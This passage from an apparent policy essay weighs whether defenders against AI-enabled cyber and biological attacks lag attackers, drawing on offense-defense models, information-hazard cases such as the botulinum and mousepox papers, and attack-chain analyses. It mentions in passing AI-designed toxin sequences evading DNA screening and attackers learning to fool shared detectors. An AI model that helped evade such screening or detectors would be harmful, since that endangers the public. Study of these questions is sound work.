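If defenders are behind now, more effort on both sides might help them catch up. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents simple models of ground invasions and of the search for software flaws. In each model, rising investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their software model supposes that a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. Each side's discoveries are random and independent of the other's, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The number of flaws that the attacker can still use is then, on average,

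A × (N − D) / N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. The number falls back to 9 when each side has found 90, and to zero when both have found all 100. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. Later, the defender has missed so few flaws that the attacker gains little from extra effort.

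Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War and that Germany went around. If both countries had doubled their resources, France might have fortified the rest of the border, and the defence would probably have done better.

According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, four conditions together are enough to produce this pattern:

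- Where the defender has covered a point as fully as possible, an attack there fails.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point this fully.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a poorly covered point.
- One breakthrough is enough to do real harm, and an attack that fails at every point does almost none.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they filled the sky. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor hits 70% of the time, 9% of the missiles get through. About one missile in a salvo of 10 gets through, and nine in a salvo of 100, so the attacker gains as both sides buy more.

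Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work. Defending against every possible toxin or virus separately looks hopeless, since nobody can list them all. Covering the places where an attacker has to buy something or where an outbreak would first show up looks more realistic, because there are many of these places but people can count them.

The software model overestimates defenders because it counts every flaw they find as fixed. Suppose that each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws, but the defender has fixed only 12% of those it found, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed in Project Glasswing by November 2026. The attacker then has 47 usable flaws instead of 25. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* raises the related objection that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only organisations that invest in defence, and many don't.

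*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models discovery and repair separately. In one comparison, letting the defender pay for faster repair as well as faster discovery cut the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units, and total costs from 6.57 to 4.10. Faster repair also made attackers less willing to invest, because a break-in was worth less to them. The figures depend on invented costs, but they support the view that funding maintainers may do more good than funding the search for more flaws.

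*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a less hopeful account of the long run. In its model, defenders who use AI can start with an advantage and lose it as they invest more, because their AI becomes a more valuable target. For example, attackers gain a lot from learning to fool a detector that every bank relies on. The two models differ mainly in what defenders invest in. Investment in permanent repairs should keep its value longer than investment in filters, because a detector can stop working once attackers have studied it.

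Which side is ahead today may not matter much. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn argues that the aim either way is to develop technology and policies that move the balance further towards defence.

### Owners, permission and invisible success

People with authority can still lack the means to act. In 2019, the Future of Life Institute held a workshop where participants played out possible futures with very advanced AI. Cussins's *Strategy Workshop Summary* reports that players felt they had too few tools, even when they seemed to hold great power. Poor coordination, sometimes within a single group, made it harder to act decisively. Players felt more able to influence events once they had set up channels for monitoring and communication.

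The summary is a set of slides with no counts, and the role-play was not specifically about misuse. It is therefore weak evidence about real governments, but the difficulty it describes is familiar from the other exercises. A countermeasure has steps too. It usually needs an owner, money, legal authority and the cooperation of other organisations, and it can fail for lack of any one of them. If each of the four has a 70% chance of being in place within a year, the chance of having all of them is

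0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

An attacker whose route fails can look for another, but a ministry whose draft law fails seldom has many alternatives ready. The steps in adopting a countermeasure also affect each other. A powerful owner can more easily secure money and partners for a measure, and a measure that nobody owns may never get either.

Repairing DNA screening needed little of this because the companies that owned the software could change it themselves. Sharing warning signs, as RAND proposes, needs all four.

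Defences also impose costs on people who mean no harm. Lohn notes that each additional defence on a computer network may slow down work, annoy users or cost money. Suppose that each of the 27 defences in the earlier example wrongly stops 2% of honest users, independently of the others. The share of honest users who run into at least one of them is

1 − 0.98²⁷ ≈ 42%

The same multiplication that makes layers effective against attackers makes them hard to live with. The attacker doesn't have to worry about inconveniencing anybody.

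Success is hard to see even when a defence works. Suppose a country faces a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack each year and spends heavily to halve it. The chance of ten years without an attack rises from about 82% to about 90%. Most likely nothing would have happened either way, so voters and finance ministers can learn almost nothing from a quiet decade about whether the money was well spent. They can see the bill and the complaints of people whom the defence wrongly stopped. A software company can count the attacks it has blocked, but an AI developer often can't tell whether a blocked request was an attack or came from a curious student.

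### The cost of keeping threats secret

Defenders need to know about a threat before they can build anything against it, but telling them may also tell attackers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this problem in general terms in *Information Hazards* (2011), which distinguishes dangerous data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from dangerous ideas, which can be enough for someone able to work out the details. Drawing attention to a weakness can also be dangerous. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm to find an effective one, and defenders who publicly agree on their worst weakness shorten that search, even if every fact they mention was already in print.

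The better a red team does its job, the more dangerous its report is. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme, a real example of how attention to a threat can encourage it.

Secrecy also does harm. In 2013, researchers reported an apparently new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence from public databases, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin was available. Other laboratories needed the sequence for the same reason, and Lewis and colleagues think that the restriction probably hindered work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The secrecy had delayed the discovery that the toxin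 was less dangerous than the researchers believed.

An earlier case, from 2001, is harder to judge. Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations modified the mousepox virus and found that it killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics thought the paper should not have been published. Other experts thought it had helped the security field, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Both sides may be right, since publication could have helped both attackers and defenders.

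Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing information in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers. The best way depends on who the attackers are. A few highly capable attackers would probably discover an easy idea themselves, so hiding it mainly hinders defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may never think of even an easy idea.

How long a countermeasure takes also depends on how many people have to act on the warning. In a forum post, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish note that for some ideas, telling one key researcher brings nearly all the benefit with very little of the risk. This worked for DNA screening, where Horvitz could reach most of the necessary people through a few companies. It can't work for a flaw in software that millions of people run, because they all have to install the repair, and by then attackers have heard about the flaw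 too. For a threat with no known defence, nobody knows who the key researcher is.

Long secrecy also makes insiders' motives and mistakes harder to check. Bostrom quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets brings status and power, which gives insiders a personal reason to keep things secret. Outsiders can't tell whether a government is withholding a report because it would help terrorists or because it would embarrass an agency. They also can't point out errors in a secret threat assessment, as the other laboratories did with the toxin.

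Some defensive tools can also be used for attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of software that finds security flaws, which helps attackers as much as it helps maintainers. Developers of such tools have to decide who may use them, which takes time even when the tools are ready. The report also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

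### The case against a built-in lag

People who compare threats with countermeasures often count an attack as soon as somebody has described it, but a defence only once it works. Most of the attacks in the exercises were only ideas or plans on the four-level maturity scale. In Arizona both teams stopped at the same level, so the blue team was not obviously behind.

Richard Moulange told 80,000 Hours that the study of AI-designed toxins was "as close as we're going to get in an unclassified setting" to proof that AI can get dangerous sequences past the screening. But the defenders finished first in that study, because their repair reached real suppliers while the attack remained an untested design.

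A real attacker has to carry out every step, and some of the hardest steps don't appear in any description of the attack. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* discusses the scientists who made poliovirus chemically in 2002. Interviews with them suggested that even virologists familiar with the method would find it difficult and slow to repeat. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. The paper argues that discussions of biosecurity dwell on how much harm a stolen discovery could do, with too little attention to how likely that harm is. It also suggests that terrorists may prefer simpler methods.

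Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled an attack as a chain of steps to examine which attackers are most dangerous. They assumed that weak attackers are far more numerous than strong ones but less likely to complete each step. In an example with invented numbers, one strong group that completes each step 90% of the time has a 35% chance of finishing ten steps. A hundred amateurs who complete each step 50% of the time can expect about 0.1 successes in total. With five steps, the strong group has a 59% chance and the amateurs can expect about three successes. A long chain protects against amateurs even if nobody has designed a defence, and an AI system that removes steps would weaken that protection.

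Sandberg and Nelson warn, as Montague (2023) points out in a reply, that one exceptionally difficult step might overturn their conclusion about which attackers pose the greatest threat. It would also be useful to know which step is the hardest, because a defence there might stop nearly everyone who isn't a state. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the barriers to biological attacks as hard to identify, and AI's effect on them as even harder to determine. This uncertainty should make sceptics cautious too, because they can't be sure that the barriers will last.

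Defenders may also be preparing for the wrong attacker. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the risk-chain model. Both think AI companies focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglect states and organised groups. If they are right, some of the missing countermeasures address an unlikely threat, and their absence matters less than it seems.

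Finally, some defences help whatever route the attackers choose, which is why Schneier preferred to spend on measures such as emergency response. In the model of routes and steps, an offline backup or spare hospital capacity works like a chokepoint after the last step, where all the routes meet. Such measures take effect only after some harm has happened. But they also help against routes that no red team has imagined, which weakens the argument that blue must answer every attack separately.

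The six cases include evidence for both sides. The biological trials support the sceptics, since few novices completed the laboratory tasks with or without AI, and none of RAND's planning cells produced a plan the judges found satisfactory. The repair of DNA screening also supports them, though gaps in the screening requirements show how slowly a repair can be adopted. Project Glasswing is the best evidence that defenders lag for reasons no exercise can remove, because the flaws it found are real and known to the maintainers, yet most are still unfixed. The RAND and Helena workshops are weaker evidence for the same view, because their plans are recent and nobody can yet say how long they will take to carry out.

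Anthropic's filters fit both accounts. The company can repair a weakness quickly because it owns the whole defence, but it does not control the other models a blocked user can turn to. The Arizona workshop provides little evidence for either account, because neither team had to carry out its ideas.
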